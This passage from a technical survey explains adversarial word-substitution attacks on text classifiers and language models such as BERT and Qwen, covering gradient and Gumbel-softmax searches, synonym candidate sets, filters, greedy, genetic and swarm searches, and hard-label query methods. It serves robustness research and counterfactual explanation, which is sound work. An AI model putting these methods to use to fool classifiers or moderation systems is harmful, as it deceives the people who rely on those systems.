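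Another option is to consider only tokens whose embeddings are close to the current one's, where the estimate is more accurate. *GlitchMiner* (2024) does this to find tokens that make language models malfunction. For counterfactuals, this works only if the word that flips the label is among those tokens. It may often be, because antonyms tend to have similar embeddings, although "good" and "bad" do not in the invented example.

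In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for texts that strongly activate particular features inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. For 50 such features, they sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best scores and recorded which ones helped. The successful replacements were spread almost evenly over these ranks, so a better score hardly raised the chance of an improvement. However, the best ranks contained a disproportionate share of the large improvements.

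When Cardoso and colleagues sampled from the entire vocabulary, tokens with better scores succeeded more often. The gradient can therefore separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but its ranking of the promising ones is poor. It also systematically undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. Even with the true loss as a check, the search often got stuck. Runs from the same starting text ended with activations that typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation in a reference collection.

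Neither measurement concerns a classifier, where the loss may curve more or less. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows that a classifier's gradients can point to the wrong words. The researchers altered a sentiment classifier so that its gradients highlighted stop words. HotFlip then tried to replace all the stop words before the words that mattered, and needed more flips to change the label.

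### Optimising a distribution over tokens

A search can also postpone the choice of words and optimise probabilities instead. Guo and colleagues use a matrix Θ (theta) with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary entry, as in soft edit distance. The softmax function turns row i into a list of probabilities π_i. The classifier then receives a blend of embeddings at each position:

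e(π_i) = Σ_j π_ij · e(j)

This is an ordinary embedding if one token has a probability of 1. Otherwise it lies between words, and the nearest word can be misleading. In the example above, a blend of 70% "good" and 30% "bad" has the embedding (0.4, 0.15), which is closest to "fine", a word that isn't in the blend. Drawing a word at random from the probabilities avoids this mistake because it can only give "good" or "bad".

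The search should therefore find probabilities that make such random draws change the label. A draw is a jump from one word to another, however, so no gradient passes through it. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces it with a smooth imitation. If one adds a random number g_ij from the Gumbel distribution to every entry of row i and takes the token with the largest sum, each token comes up with exactly its softmax probability. The trick keeps the random numbers but replaces "take the largest" with another softmax:

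π̃_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv) / T)

The temperature T controls the smoothness. Suppose the sums Θ + g are 1.2 for "good" and 1.5 for "bad", and no other token matters. Taking the largest sum gives "bad". The formula gives "bad" a weight of 57% at T = 1 and 95% at T = 0.1. As T approaches 0, the result approaches a one-hot vector, but it remains differentiable with respect to Θ at any positive T.

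*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already used the technique, to train a separate network that produces the edits. Guo and colleagues apply it directly to one text at a time and minimise

E[ℓ(e(π̃), y)] + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · (1 − BERTScore(x, π̃))

Here E is the average over random draws, and y is the original label. The loss ℓ compares the classifier's score for y with its highest score for any other label, and reaches zero once the other label leads by a margin κ. The NLL term, the negative log-likelihood under a language model, penalises clumsy text, and the BERTScore term penalises a change of meaning. All three terms are differentiable even for blends. To find a counterfactual with a particular label y′, the loss could compare the score for y with the score for y′ alone.

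The method takes 100 gradient steps, each using a batch of 10 draws. It then draws up to 100 ordinary texts from the resulting probabilities and stops at the first one that changes the label. Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,000 texts per task, counting the attack on a text as successful if any of these final draws changed the label. The accuracy of the classifier BERT fell from 95.1% to 2.5% on news items and from 93.0% to 3.0% on film reviews. Each text took about 20 seconds to produce.

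The finished probabilities are also useful in the hard-label setting. The researchers optimised them on GPT-2, where they had the gradients, and tested the resulting texts on BERT. BERT's accuracy on news items fell to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries per text.

The fluency term makes the edited text more readable. Without it, editing an item about Turkey's talks with the European Union produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the item reads smoothly but refers to "accession talks with Barcelona". The classifier moved the item from world news to business, and it is hard to say whether that label is wrong, since the edited item no longer describes anything real.

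### From blends back to text

The method needs so many draws because the optimiser lowers the loss for blends, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drawn texts may not change the label even when the optimisation succeeds. One could try to keep the blends close to real text throughout. At the start, each row of Θ has a value of 12 or 15 for the original token and 0 for all others. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%.

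The gradient is less useful very close to a one-hot vector. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, examined this on FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. With 99.994% of the probability on the original token, changes to the underlying scores hardly moved the probabilities. In the direction that should flip the label fastest, the first-order estimate became unreliable at changes far smaller than any genuine paraphrase. To study the estimate, they had to reduce the original token's share to about 42%, and a mixture like that no longer describes a definite text. Part of the problem comes from the softmax function, so the finding doesn't apply directly to HotFlip, which doesn't use softmax to represent tokens.

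A successful draw can reach the classifier as different tokens, because a user submits ordinary text and the software splits it into tokens again. For example, "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the software may split into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made a successful draw fail. A more serious limitation is that the method, like soft edit distance, cannot insert or delete tokens. The matrix is also very large given how few words usually change, with 210,000 entries for the film phrase and six million for a review of 200 tokens.

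Later methods restrict the optimiser. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) first looks for vulnerable words, then uses Gumbel-softmax to replace only pieces of them, with extra terms for visual similarity and length.

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) also adjusts probabilities, but it computes each loss on a real text that someone could write. For each position, it stores one probability that the token will change and another for each possible replacement. A language model proposes the short list of candidate replacements. In every step, the method samples 20 complete texts, computes a gradient for each and uses the average to adjust the probabilities. Sampling still has no derivative, so the update treats the sampled 0s and 1s as if they were the probabilities, which is also an approximation.

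Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with HotFlip and with a greedy search that queries the classifier to choose from the same candidate sets as TextGrad. The table shows the share of film-review sentences for which each search changed BERT's label.

| Search | At most 5% of words changed | At most 25% of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 9% | 56% |
| Greedy search | 18% | 88% |
| TextGrad | 32% | 94% |

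The method of Guo and colleagues reached 86% in the same comparison at the 25% limit, but took about 11 seconds per text, against less than 4 for TextGrad. HotFlip does worst even though it uses gradients, and it fell to 23% and 18% on two other classifiers, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Hou and colleagues attribute this to its poor choice of positions. Comparing TextGrad with the greedy search is the fairest test of the gradient, because both choose from the same words. At the 25% limit, the gradient adds only about 6 percentage points. The 5% limit allows about one change in a sentence of twenty words, so it is closer to what a counterfactual requires. There the gradient raises the success rate by three quarters, but TextGrad still fails on about two sentences in three.

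## Rules for which words may replace which

TextGrad's short list of possible replacements for each word is a candidate set. It saves time and can also stand in for a measure of distance. Edit distance treats "fine" and "bad" as equally close to "good", but a dictionary can help distinguish them. A researcher can therefore use linguistic knowledge to build a table of permitted replacements and treat each one as a small change.

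If S(w) is the candidate set of the word w, the search considers only texts that satisfy

x′_i ∈ {x_i} ∪ S(x_i) for every position i

so each word either stays or gives way to one of its candidates. Suppose "good", "film", "slow" and "start" each have three candidates and the other words of the film phrase have none. The search then has 4^4 = 256 texts to choose from, including the original. Without the table, a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 2 × 10^31 texts of seven words.

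The table doesn't rank the replacements it permits, so researchers usually limit how many words may change. In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) make classifiers harder to fool by training them on texts in which synonyms randomly replace some of the words. They set the share of words to replace instead of a radius ε around each text.

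### Synonyms from WordNet

A thesaurus is the obvious source of candidates. WordNet, a database of English, lists synonyms for each sense of a word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) combines the synonyms for all of a word's senses into one candidate set and leaves the word unchanged if it has none. For the name of a person, place or organisation, it also adds the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the original label. Substituting such a name may well change the classifier's label, but it also changes the facts stated in the text.

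Combining the synonyms for all of a word's senses can add candidates with the wrong meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the only other word WordNet lists for that sense is "commend". The candidate set also includes "urge" and "advocate", which belong to a different sense, pushing for something.

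Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements that the method of Ren and colleagues had made in news items. Only 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense of the word, while 75.4% used a synonym for a different sense. Chiang and Lee used software to identify the right sense, so some of these classifications are probably wrong. WordNet also divides senses finely, so a synonym for a neighbouring sense may still fit. Even so, one of Ren and colleagues' own examples shows the problem. Replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed the label of a favourable film review to negative. The review still recommends the film, but "laughable" reads more like an insult than a synonym for "funny".

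### Counter-fitted word vectors

Embeddings can supply candidates for words that have no synonyms in a thesaurus, because every embedding has nearest neighbours. Unfortunately, the neighbours often include antonyms. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished embeddings to minimise the sum of three penalties:

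Σ_antonyms max(0, 1 − d′(u, w)) + Σ_synonyms d′(u, w) + Σ_neighbours max(0, d′(u, w) − d(u, w))

Here d is the distance between two words before the adjustment, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and d′ is their distance afterwards. The first sum pushes listed antonyms apart until their vectors are at least perpendicular. If "cheap" and "expensive" have a cosine similarity of 0.7, their distance is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7. The second sum pulls listed synonyms together. The third keeps words that were already close from drifting apart, which preserves much of what the embeddings learned from ordinary text.

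Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from WordNet and a paraphrase database to adjust word embeddings. The adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The correlation with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58. In a test with other embeddings, the method corrected eight badly misjudged pairs, five of which were on neither list, so the effect extends beyond the listed pairs.

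In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues choose candidate replacements from a word's eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space, discarding any more than 0.5 away. They changed a classifier's label for a scathing film review from negative to positive by replacing five words, including "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters".

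### Sememes

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, use sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning, to choose candidate replacements for a word. The HowNet database describes each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using sememes from a fixed list of about 2,000. One word may replace another if the two have the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. The method reduces words to their dictionary forms before the lookup and restores the endings afterwards, so that it can also match plurals and past tenses.

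The rule yields three to four times as many candidates as the alternatives they tested. The table gives the average number per word.

| Source of candidates | Long film reviews | Film-review sentences | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings with a language-model filter | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet synonyms | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| HowNet sememes | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

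One example sentence begins "She breaks the pie dish". WordNet has no synonym for "pie". The embeddings give "tart" and "cake", but also "apple" and "shoemaker". HowNet gives 63 candidates, including "cake", "pizza", "ham" and "popcorn". Most are other foods, which the sememes apparently don't distinguish from pie. A sentiment classifier should ignore the difference between pie and ham, but one that identifies vegetarian recipes should not.

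Larger candidate sets make attacks easier. With the same search procedure, Zang and colleagues changed BERT's label for 74.4% of film-review sentences using embeddings, 80.9% using WordNet and 91.2% using sememes. In a test with another search procedure, looser limits on the embeddings raised the success rate from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful attacks that left the human label unchanged fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. That share was 72.0% for sememes, so the extra candidates did not cause a similar drop.

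### Predictions from a masked language model

WordNet, HowNet and tables of embeddings give a word the same candidate replacements in every sentence. A masked language model such as BERT, which has learned to fill in hidden words, can take the context into account. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and takes BERT's 50 most likely fillings as candidates. For "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", a fixed list of synonyms might suggest "broke", while a model that uses the context could suggest "terrible".

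A word can fit the context and still have the wrong meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that BERT may fill the gap in "the food was good" with "bad". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore leaves the original word visible to BERT. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" is just as plausible, but a model that can see "cat" tends to predict words closer to it in meaning. This is also faster, because a single pass through the model gives candidates for every position. For sentiment classifiers, Li and colleagues remove antonyms using a dictionary, although they concede that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

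Masked models can also add words, which a table of replacements cannot do. Garg and Ramakrishnan place a gap next to an existing word and let BERT fill it. On Amazon reviews, replacements alone reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 96% to 36%. When the search could choose between replacing and inserting at each position, accuracy fell to 11%.

Chiang and Lee counted the WordNet synonyms among the first 30 candidates from each source. Counter-fitted embeddings supplied 1.2 on average, and BERT supplied 0.7 with the original word visible and 0.4 with it hidden. Most of these synonyms were for the wrong sense of the word. They consider the remaining candidates, more than 27 of the 30, mostly unrelated to the original word. The count is strict, since a test based on WordNet would also reject "tart" as a synonym for "pie", but a search still needs some way to remove the bad candidates.

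### Filters

TextFooler, the attack Jin, Jin and colleagues present in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), uses a typical chain of filters. It starts with up to 50 neighbours in the counter-fitted space whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. It then keeps only candidates with the same part of speech, which would remove "afford" as a replacement for "expensive". Finally, it puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards it if the similarity between the sentence embeddings before and after the change is below a threshold. Alzantot and colleagues instead use a language model to rank a word's neighbours by how well each fits the surrounding words, and keep the best four.

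Both the part-of-speech filter and the language model would allow "bad" to replace "good" in the film phrase. Only a list of antonyms or the similarity threshold could block the substitution, and the threshold is unreliable because sentence encoders often give sentences with opposite meanings a high similarity score.

The threshold also fails to limit the total change when several words are replaced, because TextFooler compares each new text with the version just before it, which may already contain replacements. If each step keeps a cosine similarity of 0.9, it can turn the embedding by about 26 degrees, so three steps in the same direction would reduce the similarity to the original to 0.22. *BERT is Robust!*, a 2021 paper, reports that the final similarity can fall far below the threshold in this way. Fixing this and training the classifier on additional altered texts brought TextFooler's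 success rate well below the published figures.

### Rules that change the label

Most of the rules above are meant to preserve meaning, so they suit a search for errors. Finding a counterfactual whose human label also changes requires rules that deliberately alter the meaning. For example, Li and colleagues use an antonym dictionary to exclude "bad" as a replacement, but the same dictionary could be used to supply it.

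Wang and colleagues describe several such rules in their survey, including replacing a word with its antonym from WordNet, inserting "not", and swapping the subject and object. The examples in this table are invented.

| Rule | Original | Edited text | Task where the label may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its antonym | a good film | a bad film | judging sentiment |
| Insert a negation | the museum is open | the museum is not open | checking a claim against evidence |
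| Swap subject and object | the dog chased the cat | the cat chased the dog | deciding whether one sentence follows from another |

The choice of which word to replace matters as much as the rule for replacing it. Changing "slow" to its antonym "fast" in "a good film with a slow start" still leaves a positive review. Many methods therefore first look for words that contribute strongly to the prediction, for example by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the classifier's score falls. Two edits can also cancel each other out, as when "a good film" becomes "not a bad film". Some labels, such as sport and business, have no opposite. Replacing a news item's adjectives with antonyms doesn't move it from one to the other, so Wang and colleagues limit this kind of rule to tasks that depend on the meaning of individual words.

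Label-changing rules can expose errors too. If the meaning is reversed and the classifier's label stays the same, the classifier has missed something important.

### Rules for whole sentences

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses replacement rules that change meaning to test whether models that answer questions about a paragraph detect the change. It leaves the original paragraph and question unchanged and adds one sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

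One question was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" Jia and Liang replaced "domestic" with "foreign", its WordNet antonym, and "ABC" with "NBC", a nearby word in an embedding space. They then took a false answer of the right grammatical type, "Central Park", from a fixed list. About 50 handwritten rules for turning questions into statements produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers corrected the grammar of such sentences and rejected any that conflicted with the true answer. For each question, Jia and Liang added the approved sentence that most harmed the model's answer.

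They scored the answers with F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Across 16 models, the average fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. The human score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but taking the worst result from up to five versions of a text also counts ordinary mistakes. With one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged 46.6. The models seem to have relied heavily on words that the added sentence shared with the question. These texts are adversarial examples but poor counterfactuals, because the sentence about NBC adds ten words when a single edit may be enough to change the answer.

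Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, look for rewriting rules that preserve the meaning of many sentences. They translate a sentence into Portuguese and French and back again to obtain paraphrases, which they score with

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

P(x′ | x) is the probability of getting x′ from x by this route. It is misleading on its own because, when a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is split among them. Dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back makes scores for different sentences comparable.

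If a paraphrase changes the model's prediction, the method turns the difference into candidate rules. From "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?", it derives the rule "What → Which" and the narrower "What + noun → Which + noun". The method then discards any rule that preserves the meaning in less than 90% of its outputs. This removes the broad rule, which also produces "Which is he doing?". From the remaining rules, the method selects a small set that changes predictions on as many different texts as possible, and a person makes the final choice.

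Replacing "movie" with "film" turned 2% of a film-review classifier's correct predictions into errors, and replacing "is" with "was" did the same for 4%. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules and then judge automatically generated ones. The experts' rules changed 3.3% of the correct predictions, while the automatic rules they accepted changed 10.9%. On a model that answers questions about images, the figures were 3.0% and 14.2%. The experts accepted about 17 of 20 automatic rules for film reviews but fewer than 9 of 20 for the image model, so people need to check the rules. Retraining the film-review classifier on texts rewritten with the accepted rules reduced the errors those rules caused from 12.6% to 3.4%, with no significant change in its ordinary accuracy.

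### What the rules cannot reach

Word tables keep the words in their original order, and the rules of Ribeiro and colleagues rewrite only a short stretch of a sentence. In their study, a person changed a classifier's label by rewriting "Also great directing and photography" as "Photography and directing were on point", while the automatic method found no paraphrase that did so. They explain that the translation models behind the method tend to preserve sentence structure. The models are also unreliable on long texts, which restricts the method to single sentences.

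A table that lists replacements word by word also can't replace "great" with "on point", because neither word in the idiom means "great" by itself. It can easily ruin an existing idiom by turning "kick the bucket" into "kick the pail". Even small grammatical changes can be impossible. TextFooler and the method of Alzantot and colleagues never replace articles, so neither can turn "a good film" into "an excellent film".

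Words with several senses remain a problem for any fixed table. Software could identify the sense before looking up synonyms, as Chiang and Lee recommend, but it would sometimes choose the wrong one. Masked models use the context directly, but they may choose a word that fits the sentence and means something different from the original word.

Many languages lack the necessary resources. HowNet covers only English and Chinese, and counter-fitting needs lists of synonyms and antonyms. The translation models of Ribeiro and colleagues learned from one to two million pairs of matching sentences for each language pair. A masked model needs no such lists or pairs, but it needs a great deal of ordinary text. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduces Attract-Repel, a successor to counter-fitting that also uses word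 pairs linking different languages. Word lists in one language could then make up for some of what is missing in another.

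## Searching the combinations of allowed edits

A table of permitted replacements still leaves a great many texts to choose from. If a text has N words with M candidates each, the number of edited texts is

(M + 1)^N − 1

where the subtraction removes the original. For 20 words with 10 candidates each, that makes about 6.7 × 10^20 texts. A classifier that labels a thousand texts per second would need about 21 billion years for all of them.

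Most of these texts differ from the original in nearly every word, but a counterfactual should change very few. Only 200 of them have one changed word, and 19,000 have two. The same classifier could label these in about 20 seconds, and those with three changes in another 19 minutes. Trying the texts in order of distance guarantees that the first one with the desired label is as close as the table allows. This approach becomes impractical for longer texts. A review of 200 words has about 2 million versions with two changes and 1.3 billion with three, and an outsider may have to pay for each query.

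*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) describes how the TextAttack toolkit divides an attack into three parts. A transformation generates edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym from a thesaurus. Constraints filter out unsuitable results, and a search method selects which of the remaining texts to try. Researchers can change one part while keeping the others fixed, so they can compare search methods fairly.

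### Greedy search

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to measure how far the probability of the original label falls. It then goes through the words from the largest fall to the smallest and tries every candidate replacement that passes its filters. If any candidate changes the label, the search stops and returns the one that keeps the sentence embedding closest to the original's. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability most and moves on to the next word.

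In the 20-word example, the original and the 20 deletions take 21 queries, and each word the search tries to replace takes 10 more. If the label changes at the third word, the total is 51.

An important word may have no useful candidates. The method of Ren and colleagues, known as PWWS, therefore tests the candidates for every word before it decides on the order. It ranks word i by

ΔP_i · softmax(s)_i

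where ΔP_i is the fall in probability that the word's best candidate causes, and s_i is the fall when an "unknown word" marker hides the word. Because s_i cannot exceed 1, the softmax gives an indispensable word at most about 2.7 times the weight of an irrelevant one, so the effect of the actual replacement usually decides the order. The price is about 220 queries before the first replacement in the same example.

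A search with access to the model's internals can rank all the words at once. Yoo and Qi rank each word by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient for its embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Using this ranking in TextFooler cut the time to attack 1,000 film reviews from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds.

All these rankings measure each word's effect while the others stay in place, which can mislead the search. Suppose that either "good" or "great" is enough for a positive label in "a good film with great acting". Deleting either word hardly changes the probability because the other remains. Both words therefore rank near the bottom, although changing them together would flip the label.

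### When greedy search is nearly optimal

Greedy search has a guarantee if such combinations do not occur. Let F(S) be the largest fall in the original label's probability that a search can achieve by changing only words at the positions in S. The function F is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, if

F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B)

whenever B contains all of A and i lies outside B. An additional position then helps less when more positions are already available. The film with great acting violates this condition, since the second change gains far more than the first.

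Suppose that the best k positions together achieve a fall of F*, and that greedy search has so far chosen the set A. Adding all k of the best positions to A would raise F to at least F*. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding them one at a time to A must sum to at least F* − F(A), so at least one of them gains a k-th of that. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after m steps the gap is at most

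(1 − 1/k)^m · F*

After k steps, this is less than F*/e, so greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible fall.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that some neural text classifiers satisfy the condition under simplifying assumptions. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, cite that paper as showing that finding adversarial texts is NP-hard even for convex classifiers. An efficient exact method is therefore unlikely to exist.

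For counterfactuals, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers how far the probability falls, not how many edits are needed to flip the label. If two changes are just enough to flip the label, greedy search is guaranteed only 75% of the necessary fall after two changes and 94% after four. The guarantee also requires the search to measure the gains again after every change. TextFooler ranks the words once at the start, so the guarantee would not cover it even if the classifier were submodular.

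### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

A greedy search never undoes a replacement, but the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues can, because it works on 60 edited texts at a time.

Its basic operation picks a random word, favouring words with many close neighbours, and replaces it with the candidate that most raises the probability of the desired label. The algorithm applies this operation to the original text 60 separate times to create the initial population. In each generation, it queries the classifier about all 60 texts and stops if the best one has the desired label. Otherwise, it copies the best text unchanged into the next generation and creates 59 new ones. For each new text, it draws two parents, favouring better texts, takes each word at random from one of them, and applies the basic operation to the result.

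For example, the parents "a decent film with a slow start" and "a good film with a sluggish start" can produce "a decent film with a sluggish start", which combines their edits. They can also produce the original phrase, which has neither.

Alzantot and colleagues allowed up to 20 generations and changes to at most 20% of the words. On film reviews, they flipped a recurrent network's label in 97% of cases, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the basic operation on a single text succeeded in only 52% of cases and changed 19% of the words. This baseline is weak because it picks words largely at random instead of ranking them.

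Zang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocks of birds. Each of 60 "particles" is an edited text that keeps a record of the best version it has reached, and the swarm keeps a record of the best version overall. "Best" again means the highest probability for the desired label. Each word position d has a velocity v_d, which the algorithm updates by

v_d ← ω·v_d + (1 − ω)·[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

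Here x_d is the particle's current word, p_d is the word in its own best version, and g_d is the word in the swarm's best version. The function I is 1 if its two words are equal and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, so the past matters steadily less.

A particle then has some chance of moving towards its own best version, and afterwards some chance of moving towards the swarm's. When it moves, it copies each word from that version with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v_d)). The first move becomes less likely as the search goes on, and the second more likely. Finally, the particle may receive one random word replacement, with a probability that falls as more of its words differ from the original and reaches zero when half of them do.

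With v_d at 0 and ω at 0.5, the printed formula oddly gives a word that differs from both best versions a velocity of −1 and a 27% chance of being copied, while a word that already matches them gets a 73% chance. The ordinary continuous version of the method does the opposite, pulling a particle more strongly towards the best positions the farther it is from them.

Zang and colleagues compared the three kinds of search on BERT, using the same WordNet candidates for each. Their greedy search was the one from Ren and colleagues. The table shows the share of texts whose label each search changed.

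| Search | Long film reviews | Film-review sentences | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |

For the sentences, replacing greedy search with the swarm gained 16 percentage points, while keeping greedy search and switching from WordNet to the larger sememe-based candidate sets gained 10. The choice of search can therefore matter more than the choice of candidates. The ranking of search methods is less clear on an older recurrent network, where greedy search beat the genetic algorithm on image descriptions by 57.7% to 51.4%.

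### What the queries cost

The comparison gave the genetic algorithm and the swarm the same population and number of rounds, but it did not count queries. A genetic search with 60 texts and four candidates per replacement can use about 300 queries in one generation. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimate that 1,000 queries to a commercial text classifier cost 50 cents to a dollar. Sending so many similar requests may also make the provider suspicious.

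Li and Yang reduce the number of queries by learning from earlier ones, including those that failed. They train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from a text's words whether it will fool the classifier. They use its coefficients to rank the words of the next text, so they don't need to delete words to rank them. To choose replacements, they take the swap that has lowered the classifier's confidence most so far and compute the direction from the old word's vector to the new one's. For the next word, they query only the candidates that lie in roughly the same direction.

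The table gives their results for attacks on BERT with long film reviews. The remaining accuracy is the share of reviews that BERT still labelled correctly.

| Search | Queries per review | Words changed | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 6,493 | 4.9% | 45.7% |
| Genetic with learning | 212 | 7.6% | 13.6% |
| Greedy (TextFooler) | 1,134 | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| Greedy with learning | 404 | 6.1% | 13.4% |

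The drop from 6,493 to 212 queries overstates the effect of learning. Li and Yang took the figures for the plain genetic search from another paper, and their own version used a population of about 5 instead of 60 and changed more words, a disadvantage for a counterfactual. The greedy results are more convincing because learning saved nearly two thirds of the queries without changing more words. Someone who wants to explain a single decision would benefit less, since most of the saving comes from the word ranking, which is learned from attacks on other texts.

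Greedy search does much better than the plain genetic search here, contrary to the results of Zang and colleagues. This is probably because TextFooler chooses from up to 50 candidates per word, while the original genetic search keeps only four. Success rates from different papers are a poor way to compare search methods unless the candidates are the same.

### When only the label is visible

These searches all rank edits by their effect on the probability, which is unavailable in the hard-label setting, where the model returns only a label. Close to the boundary between two labels, however, a single edit can change the label, so every query is informative.

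Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, start far from the original by replacing random words with random synonyms until the label flips, or give up after changing 30% of the words. Next they test which changed words they can restore without losing the new label. They restore these one at a time, beginning with the word whose restoration brings the text closest in meaning to the original. When the old label returns, they undo the last restoration.

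The faulty sentiment classifier from the earlier example labels "a decent movie with a slow opening" negative. Restoring "film" and then "start" leaves the label negative, but restoring "good" would make it positive, so the search ends with "a decent film with a slow start", which differs from the original by one word.

The order in which the search restores the original words can affect how many edits remain. Suppose "decent" alone flips the label, and "movie" and "opening" together also flip it. If the search first changes "decent" back to "good", it is left with two edits when one would have been enough.

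After the restoration, Maheshwary and colleagues run a genetic algorithm. It ranks texts by their similarity to the original, which requires no classifier scores, and discards any text that loses the new label. Each mutation tries to restore an original word or, if that fails, to find a better synonym. The method solves the counterfactual problem in its original form, without the factor λ.

They measured how much each stage contributes, using BERT. The figures are the average share of words changed.

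| Stages used after the random start | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 24.3% | 34.6% |
| Restoration only | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Genetic algorithm only | 4.2% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

The simple restoration achieves most of the improvement, and leaving it out made the genetic algorithm at least five times slower. On film reviews, the full method changed about half as many words as TextFooler and reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, even though TextFooler uses the probabilities. Maheshwary and colleagues do not report the number of queries, which is probably large with 30 texts and up to 100 rounds.

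### Small query budgets

Several methods from 2026 limit the number of queries from the outset. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, allow 100 per text and start from the original. They look for a small "pivot set" of words that holds the prediction in place: as long as these words stay, the label should survive random changes to the others. For a set S, they estimate the probability

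p_S = P(f(z) = f(x))

where z is a randomly altered version of x that keeps the words in S. The set grows one word at a time until p_S is high enough. For "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the search first picks "great" and then adds "character".

Estimating p_S for every possible set would take more queries than the budget allows, so a bandit algorithm allocates queries among the sets. It keeps a confidence interval for each set and makes more queries where the intervals leave it unclear which set is best. PivotAttack then replaces the words in the chosen pivot set with neighbours from the counter-fitted space. Because it considers several words together, it can detect that "good" and "great" jointly support a label, which a ranking of single words misses.

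PivotAttack changed BERT's label for 9.7% to 47.5% of texts, depending on the collection. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from 2024 that was fine-tuned for the task, it succeeded on 3.9% to 46.2%. It beat most of the seven rival methods, though often by little. On Yelp reviews, for example, it flipped Qwen's label 3.9% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the next-best methods. Choosing the pivot set at random lowered its success against a recurrent network by only 3 to 5 percentage points. When it succeeded against BERT on Yelp, it had changed only 1% of the words, so it suits predictions that depend on one or two words and fails on most others.

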